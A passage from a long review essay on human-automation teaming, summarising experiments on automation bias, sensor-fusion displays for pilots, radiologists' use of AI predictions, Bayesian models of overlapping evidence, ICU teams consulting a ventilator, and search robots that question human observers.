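Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, seven had skipped the check. The other 11 had opened every necessary reading, and the readings contradicted the aid. These 11 spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right, while the students who caught the error spent more time than usual.

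In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues tried to find out what such students had taken in. They gave 88 students the most automated aid and stopped the simulation as soon as each had accepted or rejected the aid's final diagnosis, which was wrong. Eleven accepted it, and six of them had not checked everything. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the gauge had shown a much lower flow. The fifth student remembered all the contrary evidence but could not give a clear reason for following the aid.

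Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Five people are too few to show how common it is, and they may have noticed the readings and then forgotten them. But 73 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis could recall all the necessary readings, so the questions weren't too hard for people who had paid attention. The three false memories resemble the "scenario fulfillment" that the Navy's medical advisers suspected on USS Vincennes.

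This limits what an employer could prove from a log of clicks. In the first experiment, 11 of the 18 students who made the error had followed the checking procedure perfectly.

#### Having seen the aid fail

Half of the 88 students had already seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of these 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail before. Whether the aid had been right five or 20 times just before the last fault made no significant difference.

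Among the students who worked through all 20 correct diagnoses, those who had experienced an early failure took 97.4% of the necessary checking steps, while the others took 92.0%. The early-failure group's trust fell sharply after the failure and recovered slowly as the aid kept working, but their checking stayed at almost the same high level. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had found similar benefits in 2008 when students experienced the aid's failures during training. Everyone in the later experiment had received the spoken or written warning that the aid could be wrong, so experiencing a failure seems to have worked better than a warning alone.

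It is less clear how long the effect lasts. The longest sessions in this experiment took about two hours, while real operators may work with the same system for years between failures. Operators could repeat the experience in periodic training rather than waiting for the real aid to fail.

### When sensors disagree

The students could open each reading separately. Software that combines the readings and displays only the result can hide contradictions between them. *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations* (Couch and Miller, 2025), from the Air Force Institute of Technology, proposes a cockpit display that keeps such contradictions visible. In its example, one sensor indicates that an aircraft is neutral, other evidence points strongly to an enemy, and the overall result is "enemy".

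The proposed system gives three values to a hypothesis such as "this is an enemy". Belief is the support for it, disbelief is the support against it, and ignorance is the part that the evidence leaves open. The three add up to one. For combining the sensors' values, Couch and Miller cite Audun Jøsang's consensus operator, a rule that can be understood as adding up observations. If a sensor's belief is $b$, its disbelief $d$ and its ignorance $u$, it counts as having made $r$ observations for the hypothesis and $s$ against:

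$$r = \frac{2b}{u}, \qquad s = \frac{2d}{u}$$

The rule adds up these numbers over all sensors and converts the totals back:

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

Suppose a camera suggests that an aircraft is a neutral airliner, while a radar and a radio receiver suggest that it is an enemy. The camera's values amount to one observation for "enemy" and seven against. The radar's and the receiver's values each amount to seven for and one against, so the totals are 15 for and 9 against.

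| Source | Belief in "enemy" | Disbelief | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Radar | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Radio receiver | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| All three combined (rounded) | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Camera and radar only (rounded) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

Ignorance falls from 0.20 to 0.08 although the sensors contradict one another, because every observation reduces it, whether it adds to belief or disbelief. Three sensors that agreed, each with 0.50 belief, 0.30 disbelief and 0.20 ignorance, would produce the same combined values. A pilot would want to respond differently in the two cases. If the sensors agree but their readings are inconclusive, flying closer might improve them all, but if the sensors disagree, she first needs to know which one is wrong.

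If the receiver has repeated the radar's judgment, the rule counts that judgment twice, which makes an enemy seem more likely than not. When the judgment is counted only once, the evidence is evenly balanced, as the last row of the table shows.

The proposed display shows the pilot which sensors disagree. She can then use what she knows about the operation to decide which to rely on or whether to seek more information. For example, she might know that the camera is looking through thick cloud, or that an airliner is due on that route. She could also ask how old each observation is and whether two sensors share a source, but the system would have to keep that information, because the separate sensor values alone do not include it.

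A combined result can hide more than disagreement. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), published in the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's technical digest, distinguishes disagreement from three other problems. A piece of evidence may be imprecise, it may be unclear which object the evidence belongs to, or the object may be of a kind that the system has no category for. On Vincennes, the military IFF reply probably belonged to another aircraft. A display that showed the reply unaltered under the airliner's track would have made the wrong identification look better supported.

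In Couch and Miller's design, software does the sensing, combining and recommending under the pilot's supervision, and the pilot makes the final identification. They acknowledge that AI cannot speed up a decision in which a person takes full part, and they list too little time and too little expertise among the threats to human autonomy. They propose the display but report no test of whether pilots notice the disagreements it shows.

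### Choosing which sensors to show

A screen that showed every sensor's reading could soon become overcrowded. *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems* (Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that looks for the smallest set of sensors that still lets the user follow and predict whatever matters for the task. The algorithm also requires the display to show more information when the user trusts the automation less.

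The example is a robot that moves along a line and must stay above a minimum speed. It carries a camera that can turn. The possible readings are position, speed, acceleration and the camera's heading, and the algorithm counts how many of these four a user could work out from a given display. A position reading counts as three because someone who watches the position change can also work out the speed and acceleration. A speed reading counts as two, and acceleration and heading count as one each.

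A display is sufficient for the task if adding the speed reading would not increase its count. Position alone and speed alone both pass this test. Acceleration alone fails because it shows how the speed is changing but not the speed itself. The trust requirement sets a minimum count. The speed reading is enough for a user with high trust. A user with the lowest trust needs a count of at least four, and the smallest display that reaches it shows position and heading.

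With four sensors, a designer could compare all the combinations by hand. Vinod and colleagues also applied their method to a standard model of a power grid with 118 connection points, which has far too many combinations to compare by hand.

The method assumes that the automation works correctly and that the user can reconstruct the displayed quantities, which makes it less suitable for someone who needs to check for errors. Adding speed to a display that already shows position does not raise the count, so the algorithm leaves speed out. But a separate speed reading could reveal a broken position sensor, so a display for checking needs some of the redundancy that the algorithm is designed to remove.

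The trust rule is also risky if the user's trust is misplaced. In Manzey's second experiment, students who hadn't seen the aid fail trusted it more and checked it less. A display that adapted to their trust would have shown these students less, although they most needed to look. Setting the minimum by how often the automation fails would be safer.

### Time, effort and skill

Manzey's students had the skill to catch the aid's error, as the unaided group's results show. They had trained for a whole session and passed a test. Without that training, access to the readings would have helped them little, because only someone who knows what the nitrogen flow should be can see that a low flow contradicts a diagnosis.

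Students checked slightly less thoroughly when checking took more effort. In the first experiment, they took 97.6% of the necessary steps for simple faults but 91.1% for the hardest. The drop was largest with the most automated aid, whose users tended to open the readings but skip the test interventions. These students also reported the greatest reduction in workload and spent less time checking than those with the simplest aid. Reducing operators' workload therefore doesn't ensure that they will use the spare capacity to check.

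Extra time may help an operator if she gains nothing by agreeing early. In an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, which Manzey's group reviews, the most automated aid waited for a fixed interval and then acted unless the operator vetoed it. Operators with this aid spent more time checking the diagnosis than those with a less automated one. The waiting period may not be the reason, because the two groups also differed in time pressure and practice affected the results. But a designer could easily test a short delay wherever a few seconds do no harm.

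Time pressure, by contrast, made people's decisions worse in a later study with the same main title as Manzey's, *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*. An aid could reduce this harm only if its advice came after the person had made an assessment. This order also makes the two opinions closer to independent, because the aid can't influence what the person expects to see. Even so, people and aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone, so having a rushed person check the aid may be worse than having no check.

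The rifle users could properly judge the reliability of "unknown" once the researchers had told them the figure. Manzey's students could trace each diagnosis to its readings, which let more than half of them catch the aid's first error. Couch and Miller's display would also let a pilot ask which sensor supported an identification, but it would not by itself show how old the evidence was or whether two sensors were independent. None of these aids could query the user about what they had seen.

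## Clinicians and diagnostic models that see different evidence

The students in Manzey's experiments could open every reading they needed to check the aid, but a doctor and a diagnostic model may each have evidence that the other never sees. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough would suggest pneumonia, and therefore pus. Without a cough, blood and cancer become more plausible. A radiologist can check the patient's notes for a cough, but a model that reads only the image has no access to them.

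### Adding the model, the history or both

Agarwal and colleagues first released their study as a working paper in July 2023 and have revised it since. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's hospitals. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read images remotely for American hospitals. They always had the X-ray, and in some conditions they also saw the model's predictions, the patient's history, or both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

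The model was CheXpert, an academic system from 2019 trained on 224,316 X-rays. It gave the probability that a patient had each of several conditions. The researchers told the radiologists that the model did not receive the patient's history. They also showed the radiologists the model's track record and 50 sample predictions, and required them all to pass a comprehension test before starting.

The experiment had three versions. In the largest, 159 radiologists read 15 different patients in each of the four conditions. In another, 33 radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the model and then again with it. The last two versions show how a doctor's opinion of the same patient changes when she sees the model's prediction.

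No definitive test exists for most chest conditions, so five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital set the standard. The researchers averaged the experts' probabilities and counted a condition as present if the average was above 50%. Accuracy in this study therefore means agreement with the experts. The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart or the middle of the chest.

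The model's predictions agreed with the experts more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Statistically combining the model's prediction with a radiologist's own assessment produced closer agreement than 86% of the radiologists achieved. The two partners together therefore had more information than either had alone.

The radiologists didn't achieve this gain. When they saw the model's predictions, their own probabilities moved 18% closer to the model's, but on average came no closer to the experts'. Having the history reduced their average distance from the experts' verdict by 4%. Some of this small effect could come from both groups drawing the same wrong conclusion from the history, since the experts had read it too. Having the history didn't change how useful the model's predictions were.

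On average, the model's benefits and harms to radiologists cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the model when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped those who had been unsure, and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was wrong and were usually right. An ideal reasoner can't do worse with extra information, since she can always ignore it, so the radiologists must have been using the predictions wrongly.

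Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. Offering some participants a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, and the group was about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the images. Reading with the model also took about 4% longer.

### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the changes in the radiologists' opinions:

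$$\text{final odds} = (\text{own odds})^{0.88} \times (\text{strength of the prediction})^{0.26}$$

The strength of a prediction is the probability that the model gives it for a patient with the condition, divided by the probability that the model gives it for a patient without the condition. A perfect reasoner would have exponents of 1. The radiologists' exponent for the model was 0.26, so they gave its evidence far too little weight. The researchers call this error automation neglect.

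The radiologists' other error was in judging the strength of the prediction as evidence. A perfect reasoner would consider how much the prediction adds to what she has already seen. The radiologists' judgments instead best fit a formula that treats the prediction as if it were independent of their own reading, although both come from the same X-ray. This is the same double counting as in the odds example at the start, with a model in place of the datalink.

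With the numbers from that example, a radiologist who starts at 10% should go to 50% if the model has picked up something entirely new, and stay at 10% if it has only picked up the shadow she has already taken into account. The formula puts her at about 20% in both cases, which is too low for the first and too high for the second. To do better, she would need to know what the prediction was based on, but the screen showed only a probability.

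A doctor who ignores the overlap between her evidence and the model's can revise her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow puts this patient's chance at 40%. The model gives 30%. Since 30% is twice the usual rate, she may take it as further evidence of disease and raise her estimate. But the model's prediction already takes the shadow into account, so a figure as low as 30% may be a reason to lower her estimate. When the model's predictions were between 20% and 60%, the radiologists revised upwards on average, although correctly combining the evidence would have lowered their estimates.

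The researchers then sorted the cases by what the theory predicts. Where treating the evidence as independent should make radiologists adjust in the right direction but too little, the model's predictions moved them 0.095 closer to the experts on a scale from 0 to 1. Where it should make them adjust in the wrong direction, they moved 0.042 further away. The average distance from the experts across the whole study was 0.22. Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether doctors report the higher of the two probabilities, perhaps for fear of lawsuits, but this explained the data less well.

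These two errors describe average behaviour, and the researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance. Individual radiologists differed a great deal, and 48% of them improved with the model. According to later work that Agarwal and colleagues cite, experience doesn't reliably predict who benefits, but doctors with a realistic view of their own accuracy gain more.

Given these errors, the best policy was usually to leave a case to either the radiologist alone or the model alone, depending on the model's prediction. Showing the radiologist the prediction was the best option for few cases, but it would be best for many more if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) uses the same data to study how to choose among these three options, and includes a cost whenever a radiologist takes part.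 It leaves out every reading with a patient history, so it can't show how the choice changes when the radiologist knows something the model doesn't.

### Does the result hold with newer systems?

CheXpert is old by the field's standards, and the radiologists in the experiment had only hours of experience with it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Tan (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced an approved commercial tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Their data cover more than 100,000 scans.

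At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the tool flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned that the tool was reliable or stopped checking it as carefully, and the rate of agreement alone doesn't show which. Some radiologists still rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all of them.

Sometimes a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the tool had not found. In 54% of the follow-up scans done within 30 days of such cases, the radiologist and the tool agreed that there was no clot. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, but a clot can also dissolve with treatment, and doctors choose which patients to scan again.

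The monthly number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled, while reading speed and patient mortality stayed about the same. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Tan take this as a sign that the tool improved the workflow without harming patients. But the hospitals introduced it in stages without assigning it at random, and mortality is a blunt measure of whether doctors read scans correctly. The study therefore doesn't contradict Agarwal and colleagues' finding about accuracy, but it suggests that a short experiment can miss how doctors' use of a model changes over the years.

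*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) compared several ways of presenting a model's help, including one that adds retrieved supporting material to the prediction. In every version, doctors were much less accurate when the model's prediction was wrong. Radiologists were less affected than other doctors, who depended more on the model. The researchers note that the cases the model got wrong may have been harder for everyone. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by also having radiologists read the same cases without the model.

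### When it is better to withhold good advice

The radiologists' double counting raises a question for anyone who buys or builds such a model, namely how much overlap it takes before accurate advice does harm. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, answer it mathematically. Imagine that the truth about a patient is a number, such as the amount of fluid in a lung, and that the world contains many small clues to it, each equally precise and with its own independent error. The clinician has some of the clues and averages them. The agent has others, averages those, and tells her only the result. The overlap coefficient is the share of the agent's clues that she already has:

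$$\lambda = \frac{\text{clues that both have}}{\text{clues that the agent has}}$$

At zero, everything the agent knows is new to her, and at one, nothing is. Amin and colleagues then consider a clinician who knows exactly how precise the agent is but treats its average as independent of her own. Her expected squared error is

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1 + 2\lambda \cdot \frac{\tau_A}{T}\right)$$

where $\tau_A$ measures the agent's information and $T$ is the total of that, the clinician's own information $\tau_H$, and $\tau_0$, which is what everybody knows about such patients in general. We can measure all of these in clues. If all the agent's clues were new, her error would be just $1/T$. The bracket adds the penalty for the overlap.

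Suppose general knowledge is worth ten clues and the clinician has ten of her own. Without the agent, her error is 1/20, or 0.0500. The agent has three clues, two of which she already has, so $\lambda$ is 2/3 and $T$ is 23. With the agent's advice, her error is 1/23 × (1 + 4/23), or 0.0510. The advice increases her error even though it is accurate and contains a clue she lacks.

The table sets her unaided error at 100 and gives the agent more clues while keeping the overlap at two thirds.

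| Agent's clues (and how many the clinician already has) | Agent alone | Clinician who treats the advice as independent | Clinician who allows for the overlap | Clinician who sees the new clues themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (2) | 153.8 | 102.1 | 98.1 | 95.2 |
| 9 (6) | 105.3 | 97.5 | 92.3 | 87.0 |
| 12 (8) | 90.9 | 93.8 | 87.5 | 83.3 |

With three clues, a clinician who allowed for the overlap would reduce her error by 1.9 points. If she treats the advice as independent, her error is 2.1 points higher than it would be without the advice, and 4.0 points higher than if she had allowed for the overlap. With nine clues, the advice helps even a clinician who treats it as independent. With 12, the agent alone is more accurate than that clinician, but would still be less accurate than one who allowed for the overlap.

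In this example, it is best to withhold the advice until the agent has about 6.7 clues. The general rule is that advice harms such a clinician when $\lambda$ is above one half and

$$\tau_A < (\tau_0 + \tau_H)(2\lambda - 1)$$

When the clinician already has less than half of the agent's clues, even weak advice helps, because most of what the agent brings is new to her. As the overlap grows, the agent has to be stronger for its advice to help. Beyond a certain overlap, 75% in this example, the assisted clinician is never the best choice, and it is better to let whichever of the two has more clues decide alone.

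Amin and colleagues don't calculate the table's last column, but it follows from the same assumptions. It shows what a clinician loses when the agent gives her only the average of its three clues. Even if she knows that exactly one clue is new to her, she can't fully separate it from the other two, so her error is 98.1 instead of 95.2. If she could ask the agent which part was new to her and get an answer, her error would fall to 95.2, and she would no longer be tempted to count the other two clues twice.

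In the model, a better agent does not necessarily overlap less with what people already know. If a new version draws more clues from the same kinds of records, the proportion already known to people stays roughly the same. A new sensor or type of data could change that proportion. Amin and colleagues therefore recommend training systems to predict what people miss, which is a different goal from making them as accurate as possible on their own.

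They also argue that automation will inevitably become the better choice as agents improve, but this holds only if clinicians never get better at using the advice and only the size of the error matters. The paper is theoretical and contains no data. The clinician it models also differs from the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment, who gave the model's advice only about a quarter of the weight they should have. Underweighting the advice would limit the harm from double counting, but it would also waste the new information the advice contains.

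The benefit can be large when the two partners do have separate evidence. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an agent each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. An alarm from one of them means only a 6.5% chance of disease, which might not justify treatment. If both raise the alarm and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%.

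### Measuring information that nobody has used

To apply the theory, a hospital would need to know how much a model adds to what its doctors already take into account. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate this from past decisions. They assume that any information a person has used shows up in her decision, so if a signal still helps predict the outcome once her decision is known, she hasn't fully used it.

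One of their examples is the choice of whether to take an umbrella. Getting wet loses 100 points, and carrying an umbrella on a dry day loses 50. It rains on 30% of the days when a person leaves her umbrella at home. If we know only her decision, the best we can do on those days is agree with her, which loses 30 points on average. Half of those days are cloudy, with rain on 50% of them, and half are clear, with rain on 10%. If we also see the clouds, we can take the umbrella on cloudy days, losing 25 points on average, and leave it on clear days, losing 10. The overall average loss falls to 17.5 points, so the clouds contain 12.5 points' worth of information that she has not used.

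In general, the value of a signal $V$ beyond a person's decisions $D$ is

$$R(D \text{ and } V) - R(D)$$

where $R$ is the best average result that a perfect reasoner could get from that information. In practice, the researchers train one statistical model to predict outcomes from the decisions alone and another to predict them from the decisions and the signal, and then compare the results of acting on each.

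The measure also works in reverse, with the agent's predictions as $D$ and the human decisions as $V$, to show what information the human decisions contain that the agent's predictions lack. Agarwal's data contain evidence of such information. Among patients with similar model predictions, radiologists gave higher probabilities to those who had the condition than to those who didn't.

Guo and colleagues tested the idea in an online experiment where people made decisions alone and then with an AI model. Participants improved more when the model had more information that their own decisions didn't already reflect. The researchers also used the idea to develop a new kind of explanation. A common method, SHAP, shows how much each feature of a case pushed the prediction up or down. Their version shows which features provide the information that people tend to miss. Participants who saw it alongside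 the ordinary explanation improved more than those who saw only the ordinary explanation or none.

This supports Amin's advice to separate the new from the known, but the participants were online workers, and it is uncertain whether experienced doctors would respond the same way. The explanation is also based on what people in general have missed, so it doesn't account for whether the doctor looking at the screen has just read about the cough.

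The calculation needs a record of what people thought before they saw the agent's answer. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies in which clinicians recorded a diagnosis alone, then saw the advice, and then made a final decision. In one study, 12 radiologists classified 120 knee lesions on MRI scans. Many hospitals could record a first opinion too, though it takes time. The advice in all seven studies came from simulated systems, so the studies show more about how clinicians respond to advice than about how much a real system would add.

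### Do teams beat their better member?

Guo and colleagues report that a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams of people and AI do worse, on average, than the better of the two partners working alone. This is a demanding comparison, because a team can do better than its human member and still do worse than the AI, but it is the relevant one for someone who could use the better partner alone.

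The average includes experiments in which the team had little chance of winning. Rastogi and colleagues, writing before the meta-analysis, noted that many experiments give no reason to expect people to be better than the model at anything. Some use untrained online workers for tasks that need expertise. Others give the person and the model exactly the same information, which keeps the comparison controlled but removes the main thing a person might contribute. Poor results from such experiments are weak evidence about how well a doctor who has spoken to the patient would work with a model.

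Unequal information doesn't guarantee a good result. Radiologists in Agarwal's study had useful patient histories that the model lacked, yet the model's predictions were no more helpful to them than to radiologists without the histories. A team needs evidence that only one partner has and a way to distinguish it from the evidence they share.

Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, shows that whether a team outperforms its members depends on the comparison used. Suppose a doctor and an agent are each right in 80 of 100 cases, and at least one of them is right in 95. A team that always picks the right partner scores 95, which beats either member's 80. Ferrario prefers a stricter test, which compares the team with the better answer in each case rather than with the better member overall. A team that only chooses between two finished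 answers can never win by that test, because it can at best match the 95.

For yes-or-no questions, he proves the stronger result that even a team that blends two probabilities can't pass the strict test if the blend lies between them, because one partner was always at least as close to the truth. To pass, the team's probability has to be higher or lower than both partners'. For example, if doctor and agent each put the chance of disease at 70%, starting from even odds, and their evidence is independent, the combined chance is 84%. If they both relied on the same shadow, it is still 70%. A team therefore needs to know how much its members' evidence overlaps to justify going beyond their opinions.

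The strict test may be too demanding for a real hospital, which can't know in advance who will be right about each patient. A team that beats its better partner overall would still be worthwhile.

### Asking the ventilator

Most of this research pairs one doctor with one model, but hospital patients usually have a team. *Human-AI teaming: leveraging transactive memory and speaking up for enhanced team effectiveness*, by Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), reports on 180 doctors and nurses from a Swiss intensive-care unit who worked in 45 teams of four. Each team had to diagnose and treat a lifelike mannequin simulating a heart attack, severe injuries or septic shock.

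The agent was a ventilator that adjusts itself to the patient. It measures things such as oxygen levels, lung mechanics and muscle activity, and does work that doctors and nurses used to do. All participants had used it for at least six months. The ventilator could not join the discussion, so its information reached the team only if somebody looked it up and said it aloud.

The researchers coded 9,850 events on video to see what teams did directly after consulting the ventilator or a colleague. They looked at whether the team next suggested a new explanation for the patient's condition or spoke up, meaning contradicted what the team was saying or doing. Two doctors rated each team's treatment with a checklist, and the researchers split the teams into a better and a worse half.

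The results are z-values. A value above 1.96 means one event followed another more often than chance would explain, and a value below −1.96 means it did so less often.

| What came next | Better teams | Worse teams |
|---|---|---|
| New explanation, after consulting the ventilator | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Speaking up, after consulting the ventilator | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| New explanation, after asking a colleague | −2.68 | −3.03 |
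| Speaking up, after asking a colleague | −2.06 | −1.92 |

Better and worse teams consulted the ventilator about equally often. In the better teams, new explanations and objections tended to follow, but in the worse teams neither link was clear. For explanations, the z-value was 3.01 in the better teams and 1.55 in the worse teams, a difference small enough to be chance. The paper prints a p-value of 0.012 beside the 1.55, which would make that link significant, but a z-value of 1.55 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.12. The difference between better and worse teams was much larger for objections.

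Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to object when they can point to a machine's data, because colleagues are less likely to blame them for the objection. This is plausible, and it would be useful in a hierarchy where a nurse may hesitate to contradict a senior doctor. But their study only observed what teams did, and several other explanations fit its results.

A nurse who already suspects that the diagnosis is wrong may check the ventilator to confirm her suspicion and then speak up. Her doubt would then have caused both actions, and sending other nurses to the ventilator more often would not help. Better teams may also have members who know more and so recognise what an odd reading means. A sudden fall in the patient's oxygen could make people both look at the ventilator and rethink the diagnosis. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly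 choose which teams get the ventilator's information, or a prompt to consult it, and then compare the results.

The negative values for colleagues don't show that asking people is harmful either. The analysis counts only the next event, and a question to a colleague may often lead to another question before anyone proposes a new explanation, whereas looking at a screen requires no exchange.

The study still shows that people can have access to an agent's information without using it. Manzey's students, similarly, opened the right gauges but missed what they showed. Bienefeld and colleagues want clinical agents to explain at least where their knowledge comes from, including the patient group and clinical setting behind it. That would help a doctor judge whether a model trained on other hospitals' patients is reliable for her own.

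The radiologists knew that the model's predictions were based only on the X-ray, and they knew how reliable its predictions had been. But they could not ask how independent a prediction was of what they had already seen, and on average the predictions did not improve their readings. The patient's history did improve their readings, but the model had no way to request it from them and so made its predictions without it.

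## Robots that ask people for evidence

The X-ray model in Agarwal's study could not ask whether a patient had a cough, but some search robots can question people. Nisar Ahmed, an aerospace engineer at the University of Colorado Boulder, and his colleagues build robots that look for a moving target while a person watches the area through cameras. The robot asks questions such as "Is the target north of the farm?" and combines the answers with readings from its own sensors. To do this well, it needs an estimate of how often the person is right and a rule for when a question is worth the interruption.

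### A person as a sensor

Engineers describe a sensor by its error rates, such as how often a radar misses an aircraft or reports one that isn't there. They can describe a person in the same way, by how likely she is to give each answer in each situation. The robot then applies Bayes' rule to her answer, as the air-defence crew in the odds example could to a radar report.

A phrase like "in front of the fern" has no sharp boundary, so it is vaguer than a radar reading. *Closed-loop Bayesian Semantic Data Fusion for Collaborative Human-Autonomy Target Search* (Burks, Loefgren and colleagues, 2018) uses a formula that gives, for every point in a room, the probability that somebody would describe a target there with a particular phrase. If the robot asks whether the target is in front of the fern and the person answers "yes", the robot multiplies its estimate for each point by that probability.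 This raises the estimate for points well in front of the fern and lowers it for points behind it. A "no" has the opposite effect, so a person who can't find the target can still help narrow the search.

### When a question is worth asking

An answer is valuable only if it might change what the robot does. The value of information is the expected reward when the robot can hear the answer before choosing, minus the expected reward when it has to choose without it:

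$$V = \sum_{o} P(o)\,\max_{a} E[U(a) \mid o] \;-\; \max_{a} E[U(a)]$$

Here $o$ is a possible answer, $a$ an action and $U$ the reward. The robot should ask if $V$ is greater than the reward it loses by asking. *Fully Bayesian Human-Machine Data Fusion for Robust Dynamic Target Surveillance and Characterization* (Muesing, 2019), a master's thesis that Ahmed supervised, uses this rule to decide when software should hand a difficult target to an operator.

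Suppose a robot has time to search only one of two rooms for a target worth 100 points. The target has a 60% chance of being in the library and a 40% chance of being in the kitchen. If the robot doesn't ask anyone, it searches the library, and its expected score is 60 points. It could first ask a person whose answers are right 80% of the time, whichever room the target is in.

| How often the person is right | Chance of library after "library" | Chance of library after "kitchen" | Expected reward if the robot asks | Value of asking |
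|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% | 27% | 80 | 20 |
| 60% | 69% | 50% | 60 | 0 |
| 30% | 39% | 78% | 70 | 10 |

If the person is right 80% of the time, the robot should go wherever she says, and it will find the target 80% of the time. That is a 20-point gain over not asking, so asking is worthwhile if the harm from interrupting her is smaller than that. If she is right 60% of the time, "library" supports the robot's existing plan and "kitchen" makes the two rooms equally likely, so neither answer gives it a reason to change its plan. A person who is right only 30% of the time is more useful, provided the robot knows her accuracy, because it can go to the room she didn't name.

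The 60% person's answers do reduce the robot's uncertainty on average, so a robot that always asked the question that reduced its uncertainty most might interrupt her without benefit. Burks, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative human-autonomy semantic sensing through structured POMDP planning*, criticise earlier systems for choosing questions in roughly this way. Their robot judges a question by how much it should help to catch the target.

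The example also assumes that the person always replies. If she answers only half the questions, the value of asking falls from 20 to 10, but the robot may interrupt her just as often.

Robots used this rule before Ahmed's group adopted it. Muesing describes a system by Kaupp and colleagues in which a simulated robot asked people whether it could push an obstacle aside. The system tried to ask as few questions as possible without making the route less safe or efficient. It planned only one decision ahead, which keeps the calculation manageable but can miss a question whose answer would help later. Burks and colleagues' robots instead plan their movements and questions together over a longer period.

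### A robot chasing a robot

In the 2018 trial, a small wheeled robot, the "cop", chased another, the "robber", through a mock-up of a house. A person watched security cameras and could answer the cop's yes-or-no questions, volunteer statements from a fixed vocabulary, or both. She couldn't give the cop orders. The cop asked a question at every step, so its planning determined only which question to ask.

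The robot cop always caught the robber, and it tended to do so sooner when it could ask questions than when the person only volunteered information. Volunteered information still helped compared with none. Burks and colleagues take the gain from questions as evidence that the robot was asking for the right things. But the number of statements they report implies only about 15 runs with human help, spread over two floor plans.

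In one run, the person gave a series of mistaken reports after the robber had passed a camera, and the cop's estimate of the robber's location quickly became wrong. A later, correct report corrected the estimate. A robot that treated every statement as certain could not have recovered so easily, because it would already have ruled out the true location.

### A drone and 36 observers

In *HARPS*, Burks, Ray and colleagues (2021) moved the search to a simulated landscape one kilometre square. A drone searched for a target who could travel on foot or drive along roads faster than the drone could fly. The drone had only a rough map. Its human partner could outline a pond or a farm on the map and type a name for it, and the drone could then use that name in its questions. Catching the target earned 100 points, and each question subtracted one.

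The researchers first simulated the observer too, who answered 90% of questions and was right 90% of the time. The drone caught the target in 82% of 250 runs with her help and in 63% without it. They also varied how accurate the observer was and how accurate the drone assumed her to be. The drone did slightly better when it underestimated her accuracy than when it overestimated it.

Then 36 people each helped the drone in three searches of up to 15 minutes, once in each of three ways.

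| How information could pass | Targets caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No person | 19 of 40 | 47.5% |
| Drone asks, person answers | 28 of 36 | 77.8% |
| Person volunteers, drone never asks | 32 of 36 | 88.9% |
| Both | 35 of 36 | 97.2% |

The paper's table gives a catch rate of 45.5% for the drone alone, but the text gives 47.5%. No whole number of catches in 40 runs produces 45.5%.

Volunteering information led to more catches than answering the drone's questions, the reverse of the indoor result. The gap of four catches could be chance, but there are practical reasons to expect it. Participants answered only 57% of the drone's questions on average, and some said they found it hard to notice when it had asked one. Somebody who sees the target on camera can also report it at once instead of waiting for the drone to ask about the right field. But the drone's questions can target the weakest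 part of its estimate, which the person may not know. Using both channels worked best, as the hidden-profile experiments would suggest.

More information from people didn't always help. Three of the four searches with the most sketches failed. Each new landmark gave the drone more possible questions to consider, and it began to repeat routes.

### Learning how reliable somebody is

In the drone trial, the software treated the observer's accuracy and willingness to answer as fixed and known in advance. Real observers differ in both, and a robot usually can't check their answers against the right one, so it has to judge the observer and the target at the same time.

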